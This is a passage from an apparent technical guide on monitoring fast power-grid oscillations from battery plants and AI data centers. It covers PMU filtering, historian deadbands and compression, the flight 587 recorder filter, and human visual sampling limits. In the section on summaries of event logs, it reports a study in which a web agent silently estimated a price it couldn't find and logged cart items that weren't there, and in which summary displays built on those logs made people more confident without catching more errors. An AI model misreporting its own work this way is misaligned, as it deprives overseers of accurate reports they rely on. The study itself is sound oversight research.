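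Here m is the size of the swing relative to the wave. A 20 Hz swing, for example, adds waves at 40 and 80 Hz. The PMU's filter suppresses frequencies far from 60 Hz to reject noise, so it also suppresses the waves that reveal the swing. If the filter lets through a fraction W(d) of a wave d hertz from 60 Hz, the PMU reports the swing at W(d) times its true size.

Reporting more often raises the Nyquist limit but doesn't necessarily fix this. The international standard for PMUs requires accuracy for swings up to 2 Hz in P class, which is meant for fast response, and up to 5 Hz in M class, which is meant for stronger rejection of interference. These frequency limits stay the same however often the unit reports.

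Filtering also delays the measurement. The standard's example of an M-class filter for 30 reports a second uses about 19 cycles of the wave, or 0.32 seconds, centred on the moment it describes, so each result is at least 0.16 seconds old when it appears. That delay hardly matters to a person watching a screen, but it is too long for a controller that relies on the result. A delay of about an eighth of a second was enough to make the battery plant oscillate.

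### PNNL's tests

Chatterjee and colleagues fed artificial swings to a commercial PMU in the laboratory, at two reporting rates and in both classes. They tested swings at 5, 8, 15 and 27 Hz on the device, but the 20 Hz result comes from a simulation that used the standard's reference method.

| Swing | At 30 reports a second | At 60 reports a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | Full size | Full size |
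| 8 Hz | P class: little lost. M class: more lost | 9% lost in both classes |
| 15 Hz | Not visible | Weakened in both classes, more in M class |
| 20 Hz (simulation) | Not simulated | M class: about 80% lost |
| 27 Hz | Not visible | P class: 72% lost. M class: nearly all lost |

At 60 reports a second, the Nyquist limit is 30 Hz, so every swing in the table is below it. A swing must be below the limit for its frequency to be measured correctly, but its measured size can still be wrong. A buyer who checks only the reporting rate would expect this PMU to show a 27 Hz swing, but in M class it shows almost none of it.

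The researchers tested one commercial model, so the percentages may not apply to others. The device weakened the 15 and 27 Hz swings more than the standard's reference method did, which suggests that the class on the label is a poor guide above 5 Hz. Some makers state that their products are accurate over a wider range. Ou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Applicability and Limitation of Using PMU Data for High-Frequency Oscillations*, also cite earlier work that found swings above 5 Hz may be weakened.

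### Limits that depend on the instrument

Several grid operators now want to limit how much a large site's power may swing. Whether a site complies can depend on the instrument used to check it, as Chatterjee and colleagues show with a rule from Long Island's electricity utility. The rule applies to swings between 5 and 55 Hz. Software calculates power from at least 600 waveform samples a second, splits each second of data into its component frequencies, adds the sizes of neighbouring components in pairs, and averages each sum over ten seconds. Each average must stay below 3.5 MW.

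The researchers simulated a 20 Hz swing of 4.8 MW, measured from the middle to the peak. The swing broke the limit when they calculated it from the waveform, but it settled below 3.5 MW and passed when they used a P-class PMU with 120 reports a second. When they slowed the swing to 1 Hz, both methods gave the same result. Long Island's rule does not allow PMU data, so the simulation illustrates the problem rather than a loophole anyone has used.

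The filter's response explains why the swing passed. For the standard's P-class reference filter on a 60 Hz grid, W(d) is close to [sin(πd/60) / (πd/60)]². At 20 Hz it is 0.68, which reduces 4.8 MW to about 3.3 MW. At 23 Hz it is 0.60, which would reduce the Texas swing from 50 MW to 30 MW, near the PMU's 25 MW, although the accounts of the event don't identify the PMU's filter.

An operator who knows W(d) can divide the reported size by it to get the true size. Most manufacturers keep their filter designs secret, so the operator usually has to measure W(d) first by playing test swings into the device. The correction also fails where the filter removes nearly all of the signal, because dividing by a very small number magnifies the noise along with what remains of the signal.

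A better solution is for the limit to specify how power is measured. ERCOT first proposed that a large computing site's power should not vary by more than 10 MW within any 5 seconds. In June 2026, *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) presented new wording that also requires the calculation to use instantaneous voltages and currents and to preserve frequencies from 0.1 to 55 Hz. Its notes add that processing must not materially weaken the frequencies of concern. The battery plant's owner needs the same precision, because a rule that power may not swing by more than 5 MW is of little use unless it specifies the range of frequencies and the measuring instrument.

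### Why AI training makes swings persistent

New firmware fixed the defect at the mining site in Texas, but data centers that train AI models can cause a grid to oscillate even when all their equipment is working properly.

In each training step, thousands of processors calculate at the same time, drawing a lot of power, and then exchange their results, drawing less. Because the processors stay in step, the whole site's demand rises and falls for as long as the job runs, whereas in an ordinary data center the swings from many unrelated jobs largely cancel out. Chatterjee and colleagues put the main training cycle at 0.1 to 1 Hz, with faster variations during the calculation phase that may reach 5 to 59 Hz.

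An oscillation that begins with a fault usually ends when somebody repairs the fault, but a training job may repeat the same push on a generator's shaft millions of times, so even a modest swing could cause fatigue. ERCOT (2026) cites the 1970 event at the Mohave power station in Nevada, where electrical oscillations damaged a generator shaft, as an example of such damage. Mohave had a different cause, and the evidence that AI loads will do similar damage so far comes mostly from studies and simulations.

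The swings may also be faster than the training cycle suggests. Demand that jumps abruptly between two levels contains harmonics, which are components at whole-number multiples of the main frequency. In simulations on a small test grid, *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) found that a load cycling at 0.2008 Hz, or about every 5 seconds, could set off large oscillations at 0.6024 Hz because its third harmonic matched a natural frequency of the grid. A screen with readings taken every two seconds could show the 5-second cycle correctly, but it would show the 0.6024 Hz oscillation at about 0.1 Hz.

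The oscillation frequency can also change. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), Ko and Zhu simulated a grid whose dominant oscillation was near 1 Hz when large training jobs made up most of the load. With a smaller share of such jobs, a component at 1.8 Hz was stronger than the one at 1 Hz. Meier notes that changes to code, firmware and compilers can alter a site's demand. A sampling rate that was adequate at installation can become too low after a software update, which is a reason to leave a generous margin.

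### Comparing the instruments

SCADA, the system that collects measurements for a control room, typically updates every 1 to 5 seconds. The table compares it with PMUs and waveform recorders.

| | SCADA | PMU | Waveform recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per second | 0.2 to 1 | 30 to 120 | Hundreds to tens of thousands |
| Nyquist limit | 0.1 to 0.5 Hz | 15 to 60 Hz, with accuracy assured only to 2 or 5 Hz | 600 Hz at 1,200 samples a second |
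| Values per quantity per day | 17,000 to 86,000 | 2.6 to 10 million | 104 million at 1,200 samples a second |
| Main blind spot | Fast swings look slow or random | Swings above about 5 Hz look too small or vanish | Events that fail to trigger it, if it records only on a trigger |

The 0.63 Hz oscillation before the Iberian blackout was well within the range PMUs were built to measure, whereas two-second SCADA readings would have made it look like 0.13 Hz. PMUs are also already installed at many points on the grid, with synchronised clocks. For faster swings, only the waveform is reliable, but recording it produces far more data. In a Dominion Energy pilot that Chatterjee and colleagues describe, 66 substations recording 960 samples a second produced about 3.9 terabytes a day. Even over gigabit-per-second links, the data took several hours to reach the central servers.

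Most waveform recorders avoid this problem by saving data only when something triggers them, such as a sudden drop in voltage. That works well for short circuits, but a swing from a computing site may stay below the trigger level for days. Zhang and Rose (2026), in *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement*, concluded that ERCOT may need extra triggers as well as PMUs with more than 30 reports a second.

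Industry rules are beginning to address the gap. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, issued the alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) after a survey showed that most companies lacked sufficient processes for handling large loads. CLO-003, a NERC standard for computing sites, requires logs of circuit breaker operations (NERC, 2026). These logs help reconstruct a disconnection, but they record nothing during a swing that trips no breakers.

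A third arrangement puts a computer beside the recorder. The computer analyses the full waveform continuously and sends the control room only the frequency, size and duration of any swing it finds, with an alarm if necessary. Existing communication links can carry this amount of data. Chatterjee and colleagues favour this approach but say that researchers and utilities are still validating it. The computer finds only what somebody configured it to look for, so the site should keep the raw waveform long enough for engineers to check it.

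### A rule for choosing

Start with the fastest change that could do harm, and measure at about ten times that frequency, with a filter that lets the harmful change through. Then choose how to record:

- Use triggered recording if the harm always begins with an abrupt event and people need the details only afterwards.
- Use continuous analysis at the site if a change can persist or grow without an abrupt start, or if someone has to respond while it is happening.
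- Send the complete data to a central archive if engineers must compare raw measurements from several sites, or don't yet know what to look for, and the links can carry it.

The battery plant's fault grows from small swings, so a trigger could fire late. The plant therefore needs continuous analysis, and its owner can keep every measurement. At 100 measurements a second and 8 bytes each, one quantity takes up about 69 megabytes a day. Twenty quantities would need about 500 gigabytes a year, which fits on a single disk.

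The owner should check the filter in front of the controller before relying on that archive. At 100 measurements a second, a 98 Hz ripple from the plant's electronics would appear as a 2 Hz swing if the filter let it through. The controller would try to correct this false swing, and the archive would record it as if it were real. An engineer could detect the error only with a faster instrument.

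## Decide what the screen and the record leave out

A plant can measure a swing correctly and still lose it before anyone looks. Here, compression means any step that discards data between the instrument and the person, such as an average, a threshold or a written summary. The battery plant needs compression because it produces more data than a person can read. If the controller measures 20 quantities 100 times a second, it collects 2,000 numbers a second, or 40,000 in the 20 seconds between the supervisor's looks. Engineers therefore have to choose what to leave out, and the screen and the archive may need different choices.

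### Averages

An average keeps the total and removes the variation around it. If the battery screen shows the mean power over each two seconds, the supervisor can work out how much energy the plant has delivered, which is what matters for billing and for the battery's charge. When software averages a swing of frequency f over a time T, the fraction of its size that remains is at most

|sin(πfT)/(πfT)|

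A 2-second average leaves about 2.3% of a 4.1 Hz swing. A swing of 10 MW either side of 40 MW therefore becomes a ripple of at most 0.23 MW, which is too small to notice on a scale that covers the whole plant. A 1-second average leaves almost the same share, 2.4%, but a 0.1-second average would leave 75%.

Control room data often look steady during real oscillations. Slides published by NASPI (2012), an industry group for PMU users, compare PMU and SCADA records of the voltage at a wind farm over the same 40 minutes. The oscillations are obvious only in the PMU record.

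In the summer of 2022, a faulty power supply setting at an industrial site in Dominion Energy's territory made lights flicker for nearly two hours. Purcell, Wold and colleagues report in *Inverter-Based Resource (IBR), Oscillations, and Grid Reliability* that SCADA drastically understated the size of the swings, which they attribute to its low scan rate. But ERCOT's slow telemetry showed roughly the right size for the Texas swing, so averaging or a deadband may have contributed in Dominion's case.

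### Deadbands

A deadband is a range around the last stored value within which the system ignores new values. It keeps large, lasting changes and removes small ones. AVEVA's *Exception reporting* (2025) describes how this works in the PI System, a historian (a database for plant measurements). When a value falls outside the band, the software reports it along with the value just before it. Without that earlier value, a sudden jump would look like a long slope from the old level to the new one.

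Suppose the battery plant's power meter has a span of 100 MW and the deadband is 2% of that, or 2 MW. If the last stored value is 40 MW, a swing of 1.5 MW either side of it adds nothing to the archive, so the record looks the same as if the plant had been steady.

A growing swing eventually leaves the deadband, but this can happen too late for the supervisor to act. Suppose the swing starts at 0.1 MW either side of 40 MW and grows by a constant percentage each second, reaching 10 MW when the damage occurs at 8 seconds. Its size after t seconds is then 0.1 × 100^(t/8) MW, and it first exceeds a 2 MW deadband after 5.2 seconds. Halving the deadband makes the swing visible only 1.2 seconds earlier, which leaves 4 seconds before the damage and is still too late for a supervisor who needs 5 seconds to respond.

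AVEVA's *ExcDev, ExcDevPercent, ExcMax, and ExcMin* (2024) gives 1% of span as a typical deadband. It also describes the usual practice of setting the band slightly smaller than the instrument's precision, which is safer because the band removes little except noise. A percentage is risky if someone enters the wrong span. With a span of 1,000 MW instead of 100 MW, a 1% deadband would hide the battery plant's swing up to 10 MW.

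The software can also send a value after a fixed time, such as 10 minutes, even if nothing has changed. That helps engineers tell a steady reading from a broken connection, but it doesn't show a swing inside the band.

### Swinging-door compression

Historians often apply a second test to the values that get past the deadband. Swinging-door compression replaces a run of values with a straight line. AVEVA's *Compression testing* (2025) explains the steps:

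1. Start from the last archived value, A, and hold the next value, S, as a candidate for the archive.
2. Calculate the slopes of two lines from A, one to a point a distance D above S and one to a point the same distance below it. D is the tolerance.
3. When a new value, N, arrives, calculate the slope from A to N.
4. If that slope lies between the two limits, discard S and hold N instead. Recalculate the limits, but never let them widen.
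5. If it lies outside the limits, archive S and start again from there, with N as the new candidate.

The following example uses a tolerance of 2 MW and one reading a second.

| Time | Reading | Slope from 40 MW (MW/s) | Allowed slopes (MW/s) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 MW | | | Archive 40 |
| 1 s | 40.5 MW | | | Hold 40.5 |
| 2 s | 41 MW | 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | Discard 40.5, hold 41 |
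| 3 s | 41.5 MW | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | Discard 41, hold 41.5 |
| 4 s | 46 MW | 1.5 | −0.17 to 1.17 | Archive 41.5, hold 46 |

The archive now holds 40 MW at 0 seconds and 41.5 MW at 3 seconds, so anyone who plots the data later sees a straight line between the two points.

Because the limits only narrow, the line always stays within D of every value it replaces. The method therefore preserves steady ramps, large steps and the turning points of large swings. It removes noise and any swing smaller than D from top to bottom. The tolerance limits the size of each error but not the pattern of the errors, and that pattern can mislead people who analyse the archive.

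### Compressed archives

Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, tested this on three sets of flow measurements from BP plants. Each set covered nearly three hours, with one reading every 10 seconds. The first contained a persistent oscillation, the second a jerky cycle caused by a sticking valve, and the third mostly random noise from a well-tuned loop. The researchers compressed each set with the swinging-door method, rebuilt it from the archived points, and compared the result with the original.

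When the archive kept one value in ten (a compression factor of 10), the rebuilt data followed the sticking valve well. They missed some of the oscillations in the first set because the straight lines lasted, on average, longer than half an oscillation. They also lost much of the randomness in the third set.

Data rebuilt after compression also varied less than the originals, and their means shifted by a few percent of the standard deviation. Engineers look for leaks by comparing the average flow into a plant with the average flow out, so even a small error in either mean can look like a leak.

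The two data sets without a sticking valve passed a linearity test at compression factors up to 3 and failed it at 4. Engineers use such tests to find faulty valves, so compression could lead a maintenance crew to inspect a working valve. The straight lines also made the data easier to predict. A standard measure of control quality treats predictable errors as a sign of poor control, so the loops scored worse than they should have.

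Thornhill and colleagues suggest using archived data for this kind of analysis only if the compression factor is 3 or less, and then with caution. They based this rule of thumb on three data sets. Many archives far exceed the limit. In an industrial archive of 21 measurements they examined, only five had factors of 3 or less, and the highest factor was 94.

Their test for hidden compression is simple enough for anyone with a spreadsheet. On a straight line, each value is exactly halfway between its neighbours, so yᵢ₊₁ − 2yᵢ + yᵢ₋₁ is zero. If n of these differences are zero in a set of N values, the compression factor is about

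N/(N − n)

With 1,000 values and 900 zeros, for example, the factor is 10. Rounding can make differences that should be zero slightly positive or negative, so the test needs a small tolerance. It also needs data at the original sampling interval. If an archive kept 5 of 120 readings, the true factor is 24, but exporting every sixth value would give an estimate of only 4.

More recent work also found that the effect depends on the signal. In *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems* by Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues (2025), engineers at the oil company Saudi Aramco applied swinging-door compression to simulated sensor signals. A slowly changing temperature needed 32 of its 1,000 points, while a vibration signal needed 331. They report that compression lowered the standard deviation by 8%, and that overly aggressive settings hid 35% of brief anomalies.

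Several of their forecasting models, including linear regression, made smaller errors on the compressed temperature data. They suggest that compression may have made the data more useful. A simpler explanation, which follows from the work of Thornhill and colleagues, is that straight lines are easier to forecast than real temperatures. A model that accurately predicts the archived data may therefore still be poor at predicting the plant's actual temperatures.

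Careful settings can make compression nearly harmless for slow processes. Bispo, Edivaldo Junior and Lima, in *Statistical Evaluation of a Data Exception and Compression Algorithm*, tuned a deadband and a swinging-door test together for the liquid level in a simulated vessel. They cut the data by 80% and reported an accumulated error of less than a thousandth of a percent. A liquid level suits compression because it can't change much between readings, whereas the battery plant's power can reverse direction eight times a second.

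### Smoothing filters and flight 587

A smoothing filter removes noise and keeps slow changes. It makes a display steadier but can ruin a record, as investigators of the American Airlines flight 587 crash found. The Airbus A300-600 crashed shortly after taking off from New York on 12 November 2001, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. Its tail fin and rudder had come off in flight. Investigators needed to know exactly how the rudder had moved in the last few seconds, because those movements largely determined the load on the fin.

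The flight recorder stored the rudder's position only twice a second. The rudder could move at 39 degrees a second, according to *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter from the NTSB, the US accident investigation board. At the aircraft's speed, the rudder's travel was limited to 9.3 degrees either side of centre, so it could go from the centre to its limit between two recorded values.

The values were also filtered. O'Callaghan (2002), in *Group Chairman's Aircraft Performance Study*, explains that a computer smoothed the rudder signal to give the pilots a clean display, and that the recorder received the smoothed version too. The filter was a first-order lag, which can be written as

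dF/dt = (δ − F)/τ

where δ is the true position, F is the filtered position and τ is 0.434 seconds. This is the equation that earlier described the battery plant's power trailing behind its target. The filter reduces a steady swing of frequency f to 1/√(1 + (2πfτ)²) of its true size. A rudder moving back and forth once every two seconds would appear at 59% of its real travel, and a 4.1 Hz swing in a battery plant would shrink to 9%.

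To reverse the filter, engineers calculate δ = F + τ dF/dt, which requires knowing how fast the filtered value F was changing at each moment. The recorded values are half a second apart, so engineers have to guess what happened in between, and many different rudder movements fit the same record. O'Callaghan's reconstruction differed in places from one that Airbus made, yet both matched the recorder's data when passed through the filter. Investigators had to check the data against other recordings and a flight simulator before they could use them, which delayed the investigation.

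The NTSB recommended that recorders capture a "complete, accurate, and unambiguous" history of each measurement, even when a control surface reverses direction as fast as it can. It asked for this on all new aircraft and on existing ones, with a two-year deadline for models known to filter their data.

The NTSB had already asked regulators in 1994 to check for filtered data. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) surveyed manufacturers and reported no problem, but later called the survey flawed, partly because it had not adequately defined "data filtering". Airbus had understood the rules differently. Nothing in the recorded values showed that a computer had changed them, so the filter could go unnoticed without anyone hiding it.

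The FAA proposed a ban on filtering, then relaxed it. Its final rule, published in the Federal Register (2010), lets airlines filter flight-control signals only if they can show that a documented, repeatable procedure recovers the originals. Other signals are exempt from this requirement. Accelerometer readings, for example, would be unusable without filtering because of aircraft vibration.

A cheaper solution at the design stage is to split the signal before the filter, so that the display gets the filtered signal and the recorder gets the original.

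### Summaries of event logs

Software can also summarize events in words. A summary of the battery plant's log might read "Average power 40 MW, target 40 MW, no alarms", which could be true even if the power swung between 30 and 50 MW. A written summary keeps what its author, human or machine, considered important and leaves out most of the evidence a reader would need to disagree.

The best evidence on how such summaries affect supervisors comes from studies of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Their loops run in seconds or minutes, so the results concern how people read summaries, not how quickly they can stop a fast machine. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and logs its actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees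 of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used the agent with its ordinary log, which many found long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a ticket price it couldn't find, and only three of the people affected noticed.

The second study compared three shorter presentations of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a "citation" version explained the answer in text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each format came with different tasks, which may account for some of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process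 looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because the sequence of steps can look sensible even when one of them went wrong.

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with links to the full log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
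| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy was two judgements out of 48. The detailed figures imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole gain came from accepting more correct answers. The new display made people faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors. With so few participants, the differences in time and confidence are uncertain too.

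The extra confidence probably arose because the display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's own log showed as met, even when the log was wrong. In the first study, for example, one log recorded three items added to a shopping cart that had received only two. A summary should therefore draw on an independent measurement wherever possible. In the battery plant, a meter at the grid connection can provide one, so that the supervisor doesn't depend only on the controller's record of its actions.

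### Why people still need compression

Showing everything would be no better. An hour of the battery plant's power data contains 360,000 readings. On a screen 2,000 pixels wide, each column of pixels has to represent 180 of them, so the drawing software compresses the data even if nobody configured it to. Grid operators have far more data. According to OSIsoft's *Oscillation Monitoring for Large Power Systems* (2015), a typical system with just over 100 sensors collects nearly 3 terabytes a month.

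Good compression can reveal things that people would miss in the raw data. The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission grid in the US Pacific Northwest, processes more than 18,000 grid measurements a second. *Implementation and Operating Experience with Oscillation Detection Application at Bonneville Power Administration* (Kosterev, Burns and colleagues, 2016) describes how its software reduces them to four indicators for each monitored location. For each indicator, the software filters out everything outside a band of frequencies, squares what is left, averages the squares and takes the square root. Squaring makes every value positive, so the upward and downward halves of a swing don't cancel out in the average.

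The results appear on a map. If the energy in a band stays above a threshold for a set time, the indicator for that band turns red. The operator can click it to see the measurements behind the alarm. One red location suggests a local fault, while many suggest that a whole region is swinging.

In October 2014 the system detected a 0.38 Hz oscillation at a hydroelectric plant. The plant's operators had not noticed it. After the control room called, they raised the plant's output and the oscillation stopped. In another case, the output of a generator in central Oregon swung by 140 MW peak to peak for five minutes while its operator was unaware.

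However, the indicators can take up to 6 seconds to respond in the band from 1 to 5 Hz, which would include the battery plant's swing, and the alarm triggers only if the oscillation then persists. This delay is acceptable for oscillations that last minutes or hours, but it would use up most of the battery plant's 8 seconds. A summary like this can correct a supervisor's false picture of the system but still leave too little time to act.

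### What to keep

The battery plant's owner could replace each two seconds of power readings with six numbers:

| Value | Steady at 40 MW | Swinging between 30 and 50 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 MW | About 40 MW |
| Lowest | 40 MW | About 30 MW |
| Highest | 40 MW | About 50 MW |
| Largest gap from the target | 0 MW | About 10 MW |
| Times the power crossed its mean | 0 | 16 or 17 |
| Swing energy between 1 and 5 Hz | 0 MW | About 7 MW |

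The mean is nearly the same in both columns, but the other five values show the swing. The extremes give its size, and the number of crossings gives its frequency. Each full swing crosses the mean twice, so 16 or 17 crossings in two seconds mean about 4 Hz. Replacing 200 readings with six numbers gives a compression factor of 33, well above the limit of 3 that Thornhill and colleagues suggest for swinging-door archives. But the factor matters less than whether the remaining values can show the harm the owner is worried about.

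To set up the compression, an engineer can follow these steps:

1. **List the harms.** For each one, write down the change that would reveal it, with its size and frequency.
2. **Keep the extremes.** Store the lowest and highest value in every interval, calculated from the fastest measurements available and before any smoothing.
3. **Count events.** Record how often the process crossed its mean, reached a limit or switched equipment. Ignore tiny crossings, or noise will inflate the count.
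4. **Measure energy by frequency band.** Choose bands that separate the harmful swings from ordinary ones. Bonneville's slowest band first gave false alarms when power on a major line was simply ramping up or down, so test the bands on normal operation too.
5. **Keep the raw data around triggers.** Store continuous measurements in a temporary buffer, and save the period before and after each trigger. The buffer must reach back to before the fault began, which may be well before the trigger fires.
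6. **Label every reduced value.** State what the software did to it and over what period.

When software condenses two-second values into one-minute summaries, it should keep the highest high and the lowest low, add up the counts, and average the squares of the energy values before taking the square root. If it averages the highs instead, a minute with one two-second high of 50 MW and 29 of 40 MW will show a high of 40.3 MW.

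Triggers alone can miss a recurring problem. In the autumn of 2022, an alarm alerted engineers at Dominion Energy to voltage swings at a solar plant. Because the company stores all its PMU data, they could look back and see that the swings happened every sunrise and sunset, usually below the alarm threshold, and that similar ones had occurred in 2020. Seven other solar sites behaved the same way. Purcell and colleagues recommend keeping such data indefinitely. The battery plant's owner can also keep its data indefinitely and use triggers to mark the parts worth examining.

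The labels should appear beside the values. "40 MW" alone could be a single reading, an average or an old value that a deadband has not yet replaced. "40 MW, mean of 200 readings over 2 s, range 30 to 50" shows that the value is an average and how widely the readings varied. Where a deadband applies, the screen can shade a strip 2 MW either side of the line, so that a flat trace means only that the power stayed within the strip. Gaps in the data should be left blank, because a line drawn across them would be a guess.

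## Count how much one person can watch

Even a well-designed display informs supervisors only while they are looking at it. The eyes read fine detail in only one place at a time, so a supervisor with several instruments samples each of them, much as the screen samples the process. The Nyquist limit therefore applies to the supervisor's sampling too.

### Senders's model

John Senders, a human factors researcher, began testing this idea in the 1950s. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (1966), a report for NASA, Senders, Elkind and colleagues presented it as a way to calculate how many instruments a pilot can watch.

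If a needle's movements contain no frequency above W hertz, an observer has to look at it at least 2W times a second to reconstruct them. For a needle with a bandwidth of 0.1 Hz, the observer has to look at least once every 5 seconds.

Each look also takes time, and a finer reading takes longer. If A is the typical size of the needle's movements and E is the typical error the observer may make, a look has to supply log₂(A/E) bits of information. Senders and colleagues assumed, in line with the Hick-Hyman law for reaction times, that the duration of a look rises steadily with the number of bits:

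D = K log₂(A/E) + C

Here D is the duration of the look, K is the time per bit, and C is a fixed cost for moving the eyes. Multiplying D by the number of looks per second gives the share of the observer's time that one needle takes up. The total workload is the sum over all the instruments:

T = Σ 2Wᵢ [K log₂(Aᵢ/Eᵢ) + C]

If T is more than 1, the observer can't keep up. Looking more often than necessary wastes time, because each look still takes time C but the reading is so much like the last one that it adds little.

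Senders and colleagues thought each look could plausibly take 0.2 seconds per bit plus a fixed 0.1 seconds. If the battery plant's power normally has a bandwidth of 0.25 Hz, and the supervisor may misread it by a quarter of its typical movement, each look supplies 2 bits and takes 0.5 seconds. At one look every 2 seconds, the plant takes up 25% of the supervisor's time, so four such plants would take up all of it. During the fault the power swings at 4.1 Hz, and the same calculation gives 410% of the supervisor's time.

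### The 1966 experiment

To test the model, the researchers had five high school students each watch six needles with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz. The students pressed a switch whenever a needle went past 40 on a scale that ran to 50 on either side of zero. After the students had practiced for about ten hours, the researchers filmed each student's eyes for about ten minutes and used the film to work out which needle the student was looking at.

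Equipment faults spoiled the recordings of two of the five students. The other three made an average of 2.02 visible looks a second. A film can't show when someone looks at the same needle twice in a row, so Senders and colleagues estimated how many of these repeat looks they had missed. For this estimate, they assumed that observers choose the next needle at random, with a probability proportional to its bandwidth.

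| Bandwidth | Looks per second required (2W) | Looks per second on film | Looks per second after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 Hz | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.12 Hz | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 Hz | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 0.32 Hz | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.48 Hz | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.82 |

A line through the corrected figures has a slope of 1.34, while the model predicts 2. The students looked at the slowest needle almost four times as often as needed, and at the fastest about 14% less often than needed.

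Forgetting may explain the extra looks. The model allows nearly 17 seconds between looks at the slowest needle, and people may not remember a reading that long while taking thirty others. The signals were also sums of sine waves, which are easier to predict than random movement. Two of the students also watched truly random signals and found these "much harder", and the slope of their corrected figures was about 1.5.

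The slope depends heavily on the correction for missed looks. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that without it, the slope in Senders's six-needle data was only 0.61, whereas his earlier study with four needles had given 2.44. The experiments are good evidence that people look more often at faster signals, but not that the rate of looking is a fixed multiple of the bandwidth. The model's predictions about how long people look have even less support. When Senders and colleagues tried to make some needles harder to read by removing scale marks, the looks did not get longer.

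In one of the spoiled recordings, the fastest needle had failed. The student looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 in the second, 9 in the third and not at all in the tenth, and spent the time on the other five needles. This is one person's behaviour, and it was sensible because the needle never moved, but it would be dangerous in a control room, where a frozen reading can look the same as a steady process. If the battery screen shows two-second averages, its line is almost flat even on bad days, so the supervisor may gradually come to look less often than every 20 seconds.

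### The limit for one observer

In the experiments Senders knew of, a look at an aircraft-style instrument lasted about 0.4 seconds, including the eye movement, so an observer can make at most 2.5 looks a second. Each hertz of bandwidth needs two looks a second, so one person can reconstruct at most 1.25 Hz. The roughly 2 visible looks a second in the experiment give a more cautious limit of 1 Hz.

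This limit is the total for all the signals, so one person could follow ten needles of 0.1 Hz each or a single needle of 1 Hz. The estimate is for practised observers with nothing else to do, so a supervisor who also answers the phone should plan for less. The battery plant's 4.1 Hz swing alone is about four times the limit.

Eisma and colleagues explain that observers who can see how fast a needle is moving, as well as where it is, need only W looks a second instead of 2W. This would raise the limit to about 2 Hz. A graph of recent readings shows speed, which a number on a screen doesn't, and lets the supervisor see many past readings in one look. If the graph uses fast enough measurements, a person can see a 4.1 Hz swing on it without looking 8.2 times a second, but they still learn of the swing only at their next look.

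### Checking for a crossed limit

Supervisors often only need to know whether a signal has gone too high or too low, which is also what the students had to report. Supervisors seldom need to reconstruct the signal. Senders and colleagues worked out how often an observer has to look to tell whether a signal has crossed either limit.

Suppose a reading varies around its normal value with standard deviation σ, and the limit is L above normal. At the last look the reading was Y above normal. Let ρ be the correlation between two readings taken a time τ apart, which falls from 1 towards 0 as τ grows. The best estimate of the reading after a time τ is ρY, and the uncertainty around that estimate is σ√(1 − ρ²). The next look is due when

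ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²) = L

where n sets the risk the observer accepts. With n = 2.33, there is a 1% chance that the reading is above the limit when the look falls due.

Suppose that the battery's temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C and a limit 4 °C above normal, and that ρ = e^(−τ/10) with τ in minutes.

| Temperature at the last look | Time until the next look |
|---|---|
| Normal | 6.7 minutes |
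| 2 °C above normal | 80 seconds |
| 3 °C above normal | 17 seconds |

A supervisor who follows this rule can go minutes without checking a healthy reading and spend the time on one close to its limit. One person can therefore check far more signals than they could reconstruct.

The rule is weak because σ and ρ describe normal operation, and a fault can change both. The battery's power may stay within a megawatt of its target for months, which would justify very rare looks, and then swing by 10 MW within 8 seconds. Checking by eye suits slow drifts with a known pattern, but for sudden faults the time budget has to determine the interval between looks.

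Replacing a needle with an on-off indicator saves little effort. When Senders and colleagues did this for one of the six signals, the students looked at it only slightly less on average, and one of them looked at it much more. An on-off indicator gives no warning that a signal is approaching its limit, so some people may check it more often.

### What guides the eyes

Senders could not test whether people use what they last saw to decide when to look again, because he had no record of the needle's position at each look. Eisma and colleagues recorded both looks and needle positions while 86 people watched videos of six dials with the same bandwidths as in the 1966 experiment. The participants looked at irregular intervals, and were more likely to look at a dial when its needle was in certain positions or moving fast. Their looks matched the dials' bandwidths better when the fastest dials were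 in the middle of the display.

*Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) tested whether people used peripheral vision to notice that a needle was moving fast before they looked at it. In the study, 33 people watched the dials normally and through a moving window that hid everything except the dial they were looking at. With the window, they divided their attention among the dials poorly. People can't read a dial in detail with peripheral vision, but they can detect movement well enough to help them choose where to look next. Senders had designed his displays to prevent people from using peripheral vision this way and left it out of his model.

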